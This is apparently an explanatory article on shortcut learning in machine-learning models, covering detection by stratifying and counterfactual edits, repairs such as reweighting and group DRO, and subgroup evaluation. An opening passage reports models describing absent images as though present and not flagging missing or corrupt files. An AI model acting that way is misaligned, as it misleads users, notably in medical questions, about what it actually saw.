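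How the developer removes the input affects the result. GPT-5.1 did markedly worse when the researchers told it that there was no image and asked it to guess than when they left the image out without comment. A developer who announces the removal could therefore underestimate how much the model gets from the text. The models' written reasoning did not show that images were missing, because it described them in the same terms as real ones. Asadi told Live Science that a model may not report that some of a user's files are corrupt or missing. This could do harm in medical questions. Across 200 repetitions of each question, Gemini 3 Pro's diagnoses leaned towards disease, including heart attacks and skin cancer that would need urgent attention.

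#### A model of human behaviour without its instructions

Marcel Binz and colleagues trained a language model, Centaur, on data from psychology experiments and reported in *Nature* in July 2025 that it could predict people's choices in 160 tasks. The usual measure of such predictions is the negative log-likelihood, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the choice a person made. Lower scores are better. A model that always gives the person's choice a probability of 50% scores 0.69, and one that always gives it 80% scores 0.22.

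Researchers at Zhejiang University argued in *National Science Open* that Centaur had learned patterns in the answers and did not understand the tasks. According to The Brighter Side of News' *New study challenges claim that AI can think like a human*, they tested it on four tasks under three conditions:

| What the researchers changed | Result |
|---|---|
| Removed the instructions | Better than specialised psychological models on all four tasks, and better than an ordinary Llama model on two |
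| Removed everything except the record of choices | Better than the specialised models on two of four tasks |
| Replaced the instructions with an order always to choose J | Same pattern as with the instructions removed |

Centaur did best with the original text in every comparison, and the differences were statistically significant, so it made some use of the instructions. The critics expected a model that understood the tasks to fall to chance without the instructions, and to choose J when told to. Both expectations seem too strict. People tend to repeat or alternate their choices, so a record of earlier choices helps to predict the next one even for someone who has never read the instructions. And if that record shows a person choosing other letters, a good predictor has reason to ignore the instruction to choose J. The test still shows that much of Centaur's success on these tasks does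 not require understanding them, which weakens the claim that it simulates human thought. The news account includes no reply from Binz and colleagues.

### Stratifying by a suspected confounder

Stratifying means dividing the test cases into groups that share a value of the suspected confounder, such as the same hospital or the same tumour grade, and scoring the model within each group. It avoids the main weakness of masking because every input is real. A model that relies only on the confounder cannot rank cases within a group, since they all have the same value.

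Suppose a model has to predict from microscope images which of 1,000 tumours have a mutation in BRAF, a gene linked to cancer. In this invented example, 200 of the tumours have microsatellite instability (MSI), a sign that the cells fail to repair certain copying errors in their DNA. The mutation occurs in 100 of those 200 and in 40 of the other 800. A model that has learned only to recognise MSI would have an AUC of 0.80 overall, but only 0.5 within each group.

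A University of Warwick team led by Fayyaz Minhas found this kind of reliance in models that predict molecular features of a tumour from its image. Their study, published in *Nature Biomedical Engineering* in March 2026 and summarised in Technology Networks' *AI Cancer Tools Risk "Shortcut Learning"*, compared leading methods using more than 8,000 patient samples from breast, colorectal, lung and endometrial cancers. Accuracy fell substantially when the team looked only at certain groups, such as tumours with microsatellite instability (MSI) or high-grade breast cancers. A model trained to predict BRAF mutations might learn to recognise MSI and its accompanying features, and then fail when the mutation and MSI do not occur together.

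The team also compared the models with a much simpler predictor, the grade that pathologists already give each tumour based on how abnormal its cells look. For certain tasks, the grade alone gave an accuracy of around 75%, while the AI systems scored just over 80%, so the image analysis added about 5 percentage points. That gain could still be useful if it came from patients whose grade is misleading, which is another reason to report scores within each grade. The researchers see uses for the tools in research and screening, but not as replacements for molecular tests.

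A drop within groups shows that differences between the groups contributed to the overall score, but it does not always mean that the model uses the confounder. High-grade tumours resemble one another more than tumours in general do, so telling them apart may be harder. The same question arose with Badgeley and colleagues' matched hip-fracture patients. A developer can get some idea of the difficulty by scoring a second model, or a human expert, on the same groups.

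Stratifying can also leave too few cases in each group to measure performance precisely. In the invented example, the 800 tumours without MSI include only 40 with the mutation. If a model had an AUC of 0.70 in that group, the 95% margin of error would be about ±0.09. Stratifying by five yes-or-no variables would create 32 groups averaging 31 tumours each, and some might contain no mutations. In economic data, where most variables change together, some combinations of variables may not appear at all. Stratifying also doesn't control for other differences between cases, so images from two patients with the same tumour grade may still have come from different scanners.

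### Changing one feature and holding the rest fixed

A developer can create the missing comparison with a counterfactual edit, which means changing only the suspected feature of a real input and comparing the model's outputs for the two versions. Pfungst did this with Clever Hans when he kept the question the same and delayed the cue until the fourteenth tap. In the cow photographs, a developer could replace the grass behind a cow with sand. If the model's answer changes to "camel", the background caused the change, because the animal is identical in both pictures.

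That conclusion depends on the edit being clean. Pasting in a new background may leave an outline around the cow or make the lighting inconsistent. A sensible control is to paste in different grass the same way, because any change in the output then comes from the editing.

Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, automated the whole procedure for text classifiers. Their main experiment used BERT and RoBERTa, two older language networks, trained to judge whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. A language model read training examples without their labels and proposed 625 superficial patterns, each written as a short program that returns true or false for any pair of sentences. After removing duplicates and faulty programs, Ravuru and Srivastava tested the remaining patterns for correlation with the labels, corrected for multiple testing, repeated the test on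 held-out examples and kept the top ten.

The researchers next ran a quick screening test on real examples to see whether the classifiers might be using these patterns. For a pattern associated with contradiction, they looked at sentence pairs that contained it but were not contradictions. A classifier that uses the pattern should wrongly predict "contradiction" more often for those pairs than for pairs without it.

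GPT-4o then edited sentence pairs to remove each pattern while preserving the correct label. For example, the invented pair "The shop is open on Sundays" and "The shop is not open on Sundays" is a contradiction that contains the word "not". Changing the second sentence to "The shop is closed on Sundays" removes "not" and keeps the contradiction. The pattern's program checked that the pattern was gone, and a second language model, Qwen3-32B, checked that the relation between the sentences was the same. If either check failed, GPT-4o tried again with feedback on the failure.

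For each accepted edit, the researchers calculated

Δp = P(label | edited text) − P(label | original text)

where the label is the one that goes with the pattern. They counted a pattern as used if removing it lowered the probability by more than 3 percentage points on average and the fall was statistically significant. BERT used nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa six, with the same verdicts in all three training runs. Four of the patterns show the range of results. The odds ratio is how many times higher the odds of the label are when the pattern is present.

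| Pattern | Goes with | Odds ratio | Average Δp (points) | Used by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two words in common | Implication | 3.5 | −15.0 | Both |
| Negation in the second sentence | Contradiction | 2.9 | −7.9 | Both |
| "There", "is", "was" or "are" in the first sentence, "no" or "none" in the second | Contradiction | 5.4 | −6.8 | BERT only |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the first sentence, "never", "none" or "no" in the second | Contradiction | 10.0 | −7.4 | Neither |

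The pattern with the strongest correlation in the data was the only one that neither classifier was judged to use. A strong correlation need not affect a model, as Ravuru and Srivastava conclude, but this result is weak evidence for that. The average fall of 7.4 points is well past their threshold, so the pattern probably failed the significance test because there were too few examples, as it occurs in only about 1% of contradictions. The differences between the classifiers are better evidence. For the three patterns that only BERT used, RoBERTa's average change was under 3 points and indistinguishable from zero.

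As a further check, Ravuru and Srivastava applied the method to film reviews, where words such as "excellent" correlate with the label because they express the opinion that the classifier is supposed to detect. They found no exploited patterns among the 13 that the method could test, which is reassuring because it shows that the method doesn't flag everything. The classifier may still have relied on such words, because an edit that removes "excellent" but keeps the review positive will often add another word of praise.

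In an audit of 100 accepted edits, the original label was still correct for 94. When an edit turns a contradiction into something else, the classifier should change its answer, but the test wrongly counts that change as reliance on the pattern. In the worst case, six such edits in 100 would lower the average probability by about 6 points. That is too little to explain the 15-point effect of shared words, but it could account for most of a 7-point effect. RoBERTa's near-zero results suggest that the faulty edits contributed less than this.

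When several patterns occurred in the same text, GPT-4o removed them together, so Δp is an upper limit on what each one contributes. In the task of detecting toxicity in online comments, all ten selected patterns passed the test under joint removal. When the researchers removed only one pattern at a time, nine still passed on BERT.

The toxicity results also show that relying on a feature is not always a fault. Removing racial, religious and similar group terms lowered BERT's estimate of toxicity by 43 to 52 points. But the largest effect, 67 points, came from words such as "idiot" and "stupid", and most users would want a toxicity filter to detect insults.

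Counterfactual edits are harder to make in complex systems. If a developer takes an economic record from a boom and lowers hiring to a recession level but leaves spending and tax receipts unchanged, the edited record describes an economy that has never existed. The developer may learn little from the model's output about how it treats real records. Changing the related variables as well makes the record more realistic, but then the test no longer isolates the effect of hiring.

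### What these tests miss

Running several tests helps only if each one can distinguish data with a shortcut from data without one. *SHORTKIT-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 automatic detection methods on artificial data with planted shortcuts of known strength. Three methods always flagged a shortcut, even when there was none. Four others never did, because they needed information about training or predictions that the artificial data lacked. Requiring at least seven of the 12 methods to flag a shortcut removed the false alarms. Since three always flag one and four never do, this rule requires a flag from four of the remaining five, so it misses weak shortcuts, which only two of those five detected. On real chest X-rays, six to eight of 13 methods detected the patient's sex in the networks' internal representations of one dataset. Without the three methods that had always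 flagged a shortcut, three to five of ten did. Developers should therefore test any detection method on data with no shortcut before trusting its results.

The more serious gap is that stratifying and editing cannot test for a shortcut nobody has thought of, because someone must first choose the variables to stratify by or the feature to edit. Programs that propose features can extend the list of candidates, but only partly. UNMASK finds only patterns that a short program can recognise in the text, so it does not cover shortcuts based on topic or style. In the toxicity data, it recovered six of eight identity groups that human annotators had marked and missed the two largest, men and women.

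Heatmaps and removal tests do not require such a list, but they fail when the shortcut is inside the relevant region. The optic disc is the clearest example. The heatmap highlighted the disc and removing it destroyed the score, but both results would also be expected from a model that measured the disc correctly. Once someone suspects disc size, they can easily measure it and stratify by it. Developers have to start from the model's errors and look for groups of cases in which it fails unusually often when no expert has a name for the cue, such as a texture that one scanner gives to diseased and healthy tissue alike.

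## Reducing a model's reliance on a misleading feature

How a developer can repair a model depends on what they know about the misleading feature. Many established methods need its value for every training case, such as whether the cow in each photo is standing on grass or sand. Others need only data from several environments, such as different hospitals or years. A developer who has neither must use a program to estimate in which cases the feature would lead to the wrong answer.

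The simplest fix is to delete the feature from the input, but this works only if nothing else in the input carries the same information. Cropping the metal token out of the chest X-rays would have failed because other parts of the images carried that information too.

### Reweighting and its cost

In the cow and camel example, 950 of the 1,000 training photographs have the usual background and 50 are exceptions. If each exception counts 19 times in training, the 50 exceptions weigh as much as the other 950 photographs. The background then carries no information about the label, so a rule based on it scores 50% on the weighted data. A rule based on shape still scores 90%, so training now favours it.

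Reweighting lowers accuracy from 95% to 90% on photographs like the original ones, adding 50 errors per 1,000. In the region where both animals graze on the same land, it raises accuracy from 50% to 90%, removing 400 errors per 1,000. The reweighted model makes fewer errors overall if more than a ninth of the photographs come from that region. A customer who will photograph only cows on grass and camels on sand is better off with the background rule.

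Reweighting also makes the results noisier, because a few photographs now have a large influence. The effective sample size is

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights) = 1,900² / (950 + 50 × 19²) = 190

With unequal weights, the model learns from 1,000 photographs about as reliably as it would from 190 equally weighted ones, so margins of error are about 2.3 times as wide as they would be if all 1,000 had equal weight.

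A smaller weight reduces the effective sample size much less. With a weight of 3, the effective sample size is 864, and the background matches the label in 86% of the weighted data. That is below the 90% for shape, so the best rule already follows the shape when the two conflict. The background still has some influence and can decide the answer when the shape is faint. Choosing a weight means guessing how often the background will match the label where the model is used. A weight of 3 suits a region where they match 86% of the time, and a weight of 19 suits one where they match half the time.

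If the background is a useful cue in some places and useless in others, the developer can handle it separately from the shape. The model learns the shape from reweighted data, and the developer then adds a background weight for each place. The weight is 2.94 where the background agrees with the label 95% of the time and 0 where it agrees half the time. The developer needs some labelled photographs from each place to estimate the agreement, and the method assumes that the two cues err independently.

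### Training for the worst group

Reweighting does little for a network large enough to memorise the exceptions, as the hair-colour experiments showed. Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) adjusts the weights during training, but it runs into the same difficulty. It divides the training data into groups, one for each combination of label and misleading feature, and looks for the model θ that solves

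minimise over θ: the largest, over all groups g, of the average loss of θ on g

In the cow example, the background rule is wrong for every exception, so its worst-group error is 100%. The shape rule is wrong for 10% of the exceptions and 10% of the other photographs, so its worst-group error is 10% and group DRO selects it over the background rule.

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, gave an efficient training procedure. Each group g has a share q of the total weight, and the shares add up to 1. At each step, the program updates the share according to the group's current loss,

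q_g ← q_g × exp(η × loss_g)

where η is a step size. It then rescales the shares so that they add up to 1 again, and changes the model's weights to reduce the loss, counting each group in proportion to its share. Suppose two groups start with equal shares and have losses of 0.1 and 2.0. With η = 0.1, one update gives them 45% and 55%. If the losses stayed the same, the second group would have 87% after ten updates. In practice its loss falls as the model pays it more attention, and the shares settle down.

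Sagawa and colleagues tested the method on Waterbirds, a dataset they made by pasting photographs of birds onto land and water backgrounds. The training set has 4,795 images, and 95% of each kind of bird appears on its usual background. The smallest group, waterbirds on land, has 56 images. There are therefore about 3,500 landbirds on land, 1,060 waterbirds on water and 180 landbirds on water. Giving all four groups equal total weight would reduce the effective sample size to about 650.

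With standard settings, the networks fitted nearly every training image in every group, which left group DRO little to improve. Its worst-group accuracy on new images was 41.1% for hair colour, the same as with ordinary training, but 76.9% on Waterbirds, compared with 60.0%. Sagawa and colleagues then increased the penalty on large weights by a factor of 10,000 on Waterbirds, so that the networks could no longer fit every training image. Worst-group accuracy rose to 84.6% with group DRO but fell to 21.3% with ordinary training. The penalty is therefore harmful without group DRO, because a network that is trained on average loss and cannot fit every image fits the common ones at the expense of the rare ones.

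For small groups, the model still did worse on new images than on training images. To compensate, the researchers added C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the size of the group and C is a constant. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the landbirds on land. Worst-group accuracy rose to 90.5%, and average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

The next table compares the methods after a wider search for good settings. Each cell gives average accuracy followed by worst-group accuracy, in percent.

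| Task | Ordinary training | Equal weight for each group | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.0 / 63.7 | 95.1 / 88.0 | 93.5 / 91.4 |
| Hair colour | 94.9 / 47.8 | 92.9 / 83.3 | 92.9 / 88.9 |
| Relation between two sentences | 82.8 / 66.4 | 81.2 / 64.8 | 81.4 / 77.7 |

Simple reweighting achieved most of the gain on both image tasks, so it is a sensible first attempt. On the sentence task, however, it did worse than ordinary training. Sagawa and colleagues think this happened because reweighting overemphasised the rarest group. Group DRO avoids this problem because it lowers a group's weight once the model does well on that group.

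### Retraining only the last layer

Deep feature reweighting, developed by Polina Kirichenko and colleagues, takes less computation because it retrains only the network's last layer, using a small dataset with equal numbers of examples from each group. The method rests on the assumption that a network trained in the ordinary way has learned to detect the core feature but gives it too little weight in that layer. This is at least partly right for pretrained image networks, since Tsoy and Konstantinov removed most of the extra error by training the last block of layers on clean data.

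The balanced dataset should contain cases the network has not seen. Delzer and Bender (2026) report in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* that Kirichenko's team matched the performance of methods such as group DRO with a balanced set a quarter the size of the training data. The smallest group limits how large the balanced set can be. If the developer holds back 200 of the 1,000 cow and camel photographs, only about 10 will be exceptions, so the balanced set for retraining will have only about 20 photographs.

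### When only the environments are known

Martin Arjovsky and colleagues proposed invariant risk minimization in 2019 for developers who know which environment each case came from but not which feature is misleading. The method is meant to find features whose best weights are the same in every environment. Its usual form adds a penalty to the training loss when rescaling the model's output would reduce the loss in any one environment.

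Suppose half the cow photographs come from a valley, where the background matches the label 98% of the time, and half from a plain, where it matches 92% of the time. The best log-odds weight for the background is 3.89 in the valley and 2.44 on the plain, while the best weight for shape is 2.20 in both. No single background weight is right for both places, so the penalty pushes the model towards shape. If the background matched 95% of the time in both places, its best weight would be the same in each, and the penalty would not discourage the shortcut. The same problem arises with a set of hospitals that all follow the same treatment protocol. The method can also discard a core feature if its relation to the label differs between environments.

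Two of the method's inventors, Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz, later published a benchmark in which well-tuned ordinary training matched the specialised methods. Delzer and Bender list it among several independent comparisons with mixed results. The benchmark tested models in environments that were absent from training, and the methods had no information about which feature would change. Sagawa and colleagues, by contrast, gave group DRO a label for the misleading feature in every image, so the benchmark does not contradict their results on Waterbirds. A developer without such labels should tune an ordinary model carefully before trying anything more complicated, and should be wary of a new method that has only beaten a poorly tuned one.

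### When nobody has labelled the feature

Some methods infer the groups from a model's mistakes. In one called Just Train Twice, the developer trains a weak first model, gives extra weight to the examples it gets wrong, and trains the final model on the reweighted data. If the first model uses the background, its mistakes are the 50 exceptions, which are the photographs that need extra weight.

The procedure can backfire if the first model uses the shape. Its mistakes are the 100 photographs in which the software misreads the animal, and the background predicts the correct label in 95 of those. With a weight of 9 on each mistake, predictions from shape would be 50% accurate on the weighted data and predictions from the background 95% accurate, so the final model would learn to use the background. Mislabelled photographs also count as mistakes and get extra weight. The developer should therefore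 check a sample of the mistakes before using them.

*Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning* (Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller, 2025) also uses a small language model's mistakes, but without reweighting the training examples. The method blends the network's internal representation of each common example with that of a misclassified example with the same label, which contributes up to half of the blend. For instance, a non-toxic comment containing the word "male" might be blended with a non-toxic comment about women, which weakens the link between the word and the label.

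Across three sentence-comparison tasks, average accuracy on tests where the shortcuts fail was 50.7% for ordinary training, 62.2% for Just Train Twice, 62.8% for last-layer retraining, 63.2% for group DRO and 67.1% for the new method. All five scored between 86.8% and 87.8% on ordinary test data. The new method's inventors ran this comparison, so its lead needs independent confirmation. The three older methods scored within a point of one another and more than 11 points above ordinary training, so the choice among them matters much less than whether one is used at all.

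Developers can also look for groups with Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which clusters the attribution heatmaps of many images in the hope that each cluster corresponds to a different decision rule. Delzer and Bender found that it identified the groups almost perfectly when the misleading feature was background brightness in simple artificial images. When the feature was a watermark of varying strength on photographs of faces, only 6 of the 30 images it placed in one rare group belonged there. When the model classified hair colour, SpRAy grouped the photographs by background colour instead of gender. Fully automatic clustering almost never worked, so the researchers usually had to draw the clusters by hand, knowing what they were looking for.

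#### Removing training examples

A developer who knows the groups can balance them by discarding common cases. In the cow example, this would leave only 100 of the 1,000 photographs, so reweighting is usually better. Without group labels, a program can score each example by how difficult it is for a model and keep the hardest ones. These should include the exceptions, which are difficult for a model that uses a shortcut.

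In *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of data pruning on ten datasets, using five ways of scoring examples and several rules for choosing among them. Keeping difficult examples sometimes weakened the misleading correlation but did not reliably improve accuracy on the worst group. Subsets that gave similar average accuracy could differ greatly in worst-group accuracy. Models trained on small random subsets of Waterbirds kept high average accuracy, but their worst-group accuracy fell substantially.

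Nagarajan and colleagues' geometric skew suggests one reason a less biased subset might not help. In the example with faint photographs, the model used the background because shape was too weak a signal for faint cows on grass. A rule that keeps difficult examples would keep those photographs. Removing the faint photographs from training would work better, at least in that simple case. The max-margin model would then have a weight of 1 on shape and 0 on background, and it would still identify a faint cow on sand, with a total of 0.2. But a developer can only remove the right examples after working out why they are difficult.

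### Which methods work with few exceptions

Most of these methods first succeeded on datasets with many exceptions to the misleading pattern, at least in the validation data used to choose settings. Delzer and Bender tested five methods on much scarcer data. Eight of their nine datasets had 800 training images and 200 validation images. In the most strongly biased versions, the misleading feature matched the label 98% of the time, leaving each rare group with 8 training images and 2 validation images. The ninth dataset contained microscope images of ovarian follicles, where size is a misleading sign of maturity. Its smallest group had 93 training images.

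Three of the methods use explanations of the model. P-ClArC finds and removes the direction in the network's internal representation that corresponds to the misleading feature. RR-ClArC keeps the direction but penalises the network for responding to it. Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) edits each image until the model's prediction changes. A teacher, ideally a human expert, then judges whether the correct label has changed too. If it hasn't, CFKD adds the edited image to the training data with its original label. In the cow example, this would add images of cows on sand.

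The table averages Delzer and Bender's results over the nine datasets, using the true group labels for every method that needs them.

| Method | Average over the groups (%) | Worst group (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 65 | 22 |
| Last-layer retraining | 69 | 36 |
| Group DRO | 71 | 48 |
| P-ClArC | 75 | 48 |
| RR-ClArC | 79 | 61 |
| CFKD | 84 | 63 |

CFKD had the highest average accuracy in six of the nine datasets, which makes sense because it creates new exceptions while the other methods reuse the same eight. But the comparison favoured CFKD because its teacher was a model trained on balanced data, which gave it information that the other methods lacked. Bender is also the lead inventor of CFKD. The method failed on one version of a dataset of tissue images from two hospitals, where average accuracy stayed at 75.4% and worst-group accuracy fell from 42.1% to 36.2%. The researchers could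 not find out why.

The older methods were at a disadvantage. Last-layer retraining had no held-out data, and in most cases the network already classified all 32 retraining images correctly, which left almost no error to learn from. On the follicle images, with 93 images per group, last-layer retraining had the best worst-group accuracy, 70.8%. Delzer and Bender also applied group DRO to networks that had already memorised the exceptions, whereas developers normally use it from the start. The results are therefore better evidence of what happens with eight exceptions than of which method is best in general.

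A shortage of exceptions also makes it hard to choose settings. A model that classifies half of a rare group correctly has a 25% chance of getting both of the group's validation images right. Among 20 such models with independent results, at least one will almost certainly get both right and look perfect. RR-ClArC has many settings to choose, and its results varied widely with them. When the researchers used SpRAy's inaccurate labels for the follicle images, RR-ClArC's validation scores were no better than chance for identifying good models. Group DRO has fewer settings, which probably explains its steadier results. With so few exceptions, a developer may gain more by labelling extra ones for validation than by trying another method.

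### Language models after pretraining

Developers usually adapt a pretrained language model by giving it examples of good answers, and these examples can contain shortcuts too. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) compared three methods of adapting a model. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce good answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains it to favour the better answer in each pair. Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) trains it on answers individually marked as good or bad.

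The researchers planted misleading patterns in either 10% or 90% of the training data. They trained Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion weights on nine datasets, which made 162 models in total. The table shows how average accuracy changed, in percent, when the share of affected data rose from 10% to 90%.

| Pattern in the good answers | SFT | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics: contain an irrelevant word | 55.1 → 56.7 | 77.5 → 78.1 | 80.2 → 80.7 |
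| Mathematics: always between 1 and 5 | 53.8 → 64.3 | 78.7 → 77.9 | 80.0 → 75.1 |
| Questions about a document: contain a date | 39.9 → 42.3 | 31.1 → 30.2 | 30.4 → 31.7 |
| Questions about a document: always "no answer" | 46.5 → 10.8 | 30.9 → 28.4 | 30.7 → 20.0 |

Shuieh and colleagues conclude that DPO and KTO suit mathematics and SFT suits questions about documents. The table supports this as a description of accuracy but is weak evidence about reliance on shortcuts. The gaps between methods were already there when only 10% of the data was affected, and the researchers report no results for clean data. SFT also went through the data three times, while the other methods went through it once, and its step sizes were four to seven times as large as theirs. SFT may have changed the models more simply because of these training settings.

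The comparison within each method is more informative. Adding an irrelevant word or date to most of the good answers hardly affected accuracy, perhaps because the models could still learn from the correct answers. Accuracy fell most when nearly all the good answers were "no answer", which left SFT with few real answers to imitate. When preparing such data, checking that the answers cover the full range of the task is therefore probably more urgent than removing every irrelevant word.

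### When to collect new data or use known physics

If the background matches the label in every training photograph, reweighting, group DRO and last-layer retraining are impossible because they all need exceptions. The developer then has to collect exceptions or create them by editing photographs. Even when some exceptions exist, a new one helps far more than another ordinary case. In the cow example, 50 more exceptions would raise the effective sample size from 190 to 362, while 950 more photographs with the usual background would raise it only to 195.

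Collecting more data is the better choice when a developer can find exceptions at a reasonable cost, for example by asking a second hospital for scans or photographing cows on a beach. But a developer can't create another recession, and may have to wait a decade for one. When the exceptions can't be collected, known physics or other established relations can sometimes replace the missing data, as the simulated diffraction patterns did in the alloy study.

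A developer can also build a known relation into the model. In the epidemic example, if clinical studies show that patients stay infectious for ten days, the developer can fix D at 10. Then β, the number of people each patient infects per day, must be 0.3 to match the early growth rate of 0.2 per day.

A built-in relation excludes only the shortcuts that violate it. A river model that must conserve water can still predict floods from the calendar. If the relation is wrong or incomplete, the model will compensate by changing how it uses the other variables. A malaria model with a fixed formula for the effect of rain and no term for immunity might fit past outbreaks by adjusting something else, and then fail when immunity changes. A built-in relation is most useful when it has been well tested under the conditions where the model will be used, and when it constrains the part of the system that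 the data leave uncertain.

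## Testing beyond the average score

Developers usually summarize a model's performance by its average accuracy on held-out records. That average can stay high while the model fails badly on a small part of the data.

Suppose a model is 97% accurate on 1,000,000 records, of which 20,000 (2%) come from an unusual type of scanner. It is 97% accurate on those too, so it makes 600 errors in the subgroup and 30,000 in total. Then the manufacturer updates the scanner's software, and accuracy in the subgroup falls to 60%. The subgroup now has 8,000 errors, but overall accuracy falls only to 96.3%. The overall drop in accuracy is the subgroup's share of the records multiplied by the subgroup's drop, 0.02 × 37, or about 0.7 points. Even if the model got all 20,000 records wrong, its overall accuracy would still be 95.1%.

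A larger test set makes the average more precise but does not reveal the problem. The margin of error on the 96.3% is about ±0.4 points with 10,000 records and ±0.04 with 1,000,000, but the average still doesn't show the accuracy on scanner records. The 20,000 scanner records are enough to measure that accuracy to within 0.7 points, provided somebody scores them separately.

The average can even rise while a subgroup fails. If a new version of the model had raised accuracy on the other records from 97% to 98%, the overall score would have risen to 97.2%. The failure may become obvious only at another hospital. If the unusual scanner produces 20% of the records there, a model that scores 60% on that scanner's records and 97% on the rest averages 89.6%.

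### Worst-group accuracy

In the scanner example, the worst-group accuracy is 60%. Someone has to define the subgroups first, and the result depends on how they do it. In the cow and camel photographs, the background rule is 95% accurate for each animal and on each background (if the exceptions are split evenly). Its failure shows up only in combinations of animal and background, so developers should define subgroups as group DRO does, by combining the label with each feature they suspect. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) lists features that earlier studies found models using, including image textures, rare words, doctors' rules of thumb, gender and race.

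The lowest of many scores also depends partly on luck. If a model is 90% accurate in each of 20 subgroups and the developer tests 50 cases from each, the worst subgroup will typically score about 82%. A developer who reports only that figure will make the model look worse than it is.

When a developer uses small groups to choose among models, the error goes the other way, and the scores tend to be too high. In the experiments with two validation images per rare group, Delzer and Bender found that the repaired models' validation scores were consistently much higher than their test scores. For hair colour, relying on the validation images also led the researchers to apply the repair at the wrong place in the network, and the model they selected did worse on new photographs than another they had already trained.

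### Whether the best model stays the best

Most developers train several models and keep the one with the highest in-distribution score. They expect it to lose some accuracy on other data, but this doesn't affect the choice if the models' ranking stays the same. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found in *Accuracy on the Line* that the ranking often carries over. Models with higher in-distribution accuracy also had higher out-of-distribution accuracy on variants of two standard photograph collections, on satellite images and on pictures from wildlife cameras. This held across different types of network, settings, amounts of data and lengths of training.

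The name comes from a plot with one dot per model, in which the dots lie close to a straight line. The line is straight only after converting each accuracy to a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. If the converted out-of-distribution value is always half the in-distribution one, a model that scores 84% in-distribution scores 69% out-of-distribution, and a model that scores 97.7% in-distribution scores 84%. Both models lose a lot of accuracy, but their ranking stays the same.

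Miller and colleagues also reported weaker correlations, for example with some artificial distortions of photographs and with Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from several hospitals used to test tumour detection. Teney, Oh and colleagues found that the correlation on Camelyon17 could reverse (*ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, 2022). They took ten networks that the dataset's creators had trained from different random seeds, then retrained the last layer of each many times, for one to ten passes through the data. Within nearly every network, the versions that did better on the training hospitals tended to do worse on the new one.

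In-distribution accuracy varied little, and some of the patterns are visible only in magnified plots. The reversal became obvious when the team trained another 24,000 last layers with a method that pushes models to rely on different features. Among these models, accuracy at the new hospital first rose with accuracy at the old ones, then fell.

Few developers would train models that way, but Teney and colleagues also found reversals, to varying degrees, with ordinary training methods on four of five other datasets. On Waterbirds, models often reached their best in-distribution and out-of-distribution scores at different stages of training. The cow example has the same trade-off, because the background rule is more accurate than the shape rule on the training photographs but less accurate in the new region.

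Teney and colleagues think that earlier studies missed reversals because of which models they compared. When Teney's team kept only the versions trained for ten passes and plotted all ten networks together, the reversal disappeared from their own data. Some studies had also discarded every model whose in-distribution score was below the maximum, which removes the models that would show a trade-off. The team does not claim to know how common reversals are. But a developer can't assume a new task is free of them, so it is worth saving versions from several stages of training and comparing them on validation data from a second source.

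### Reversals inside the new data

Even when the better of two models stays ahead on new data overall, it can do worse on part of that data. In an invented example, model A scores 90% at the first hospital and model B scores 95%. At a second hospital, A scores 85% and B 95% on the three-quarters of patients who are typical, but A scores 70% and B 55% on the rest. B still scores higher overall at the second hospital, 85% to about 81%, although it scores 15 points lower on a quarter of the patients.

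Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, developed a method called OODSelect to search for such parts without knowing in advance what the cases have in common. They first trained between 710 and 4,200 varied models per task and recorded which of the new cases each model got right. The program then looked for a subset of a given size S on which accuracy correlated as negatively as possible with in-distribution accuracy. Trying every subset is impossible, so the program gives each case a weight s between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights gradually to minimise

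correlation(in-distribution accuracy, accuracy on the weighted cases) + λ(S − sum of the weights)²

The second term keeps the subset close to the chosen size, and λ sets how strictly. The researchers used 60% of the models to select the cases, 20% to choose settings and the last 20% to measure the final correlation.

For each set of new data, the table shows the largest subset in which the correlation was about −0.3 or lower. The researchers rounded the percentages. The last column uses rank correlation, which is less sensitive to a few extreme models.

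| New data | Cases | Correlation, all cases | Largest subset | Correlation, subset | Rank correlation, subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 0.85 | 55,000 (75%) | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| Online comments | 52,823 | 0.98 | 25,000 (50%) | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Tissue images, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 0.80 | 60,000 (40%) | −0.62 | 0.28 |
| Everyday photographs | 2,656 | 0.95 | 800 (30%) | −0.33 | −0.43 |
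| Tissue images, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 0.99 | 35,000 (25%) | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Wildlife cameras | 6,122 | 0.89 | 1,500 (25%) | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| Sketches of objects | 3,929 | 0.81 | 250 (6%) | −0.30 | 0.35 |

Salaudeen and colleagues report that rank correlation leads to the same conclusions, which is true for five of the seven rows. In the other two, the sketches and hospital 5, the better models still tended to rank higher within the subset, so a few extreme models probably produced the negative correlation.

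#### Hard cases and reversed cases

Good and bad models alike fail on blurred photographs, so a subset of them would not reveal shortcuts. To check that OODSelect wasn't just picking hard images like these, the researchers compared its subsets with random ones and with the cases that the most models got wrong. Random subsets of more than a few hundred X-rays kept a strong positive correlation. For the 1,000 hardest X-rays, the correlation was 0, presumably because almost every model got almost all of them wrong, which left no differences between models to correlate. The correlation for OODSelect's subset of the same size was −0.93.

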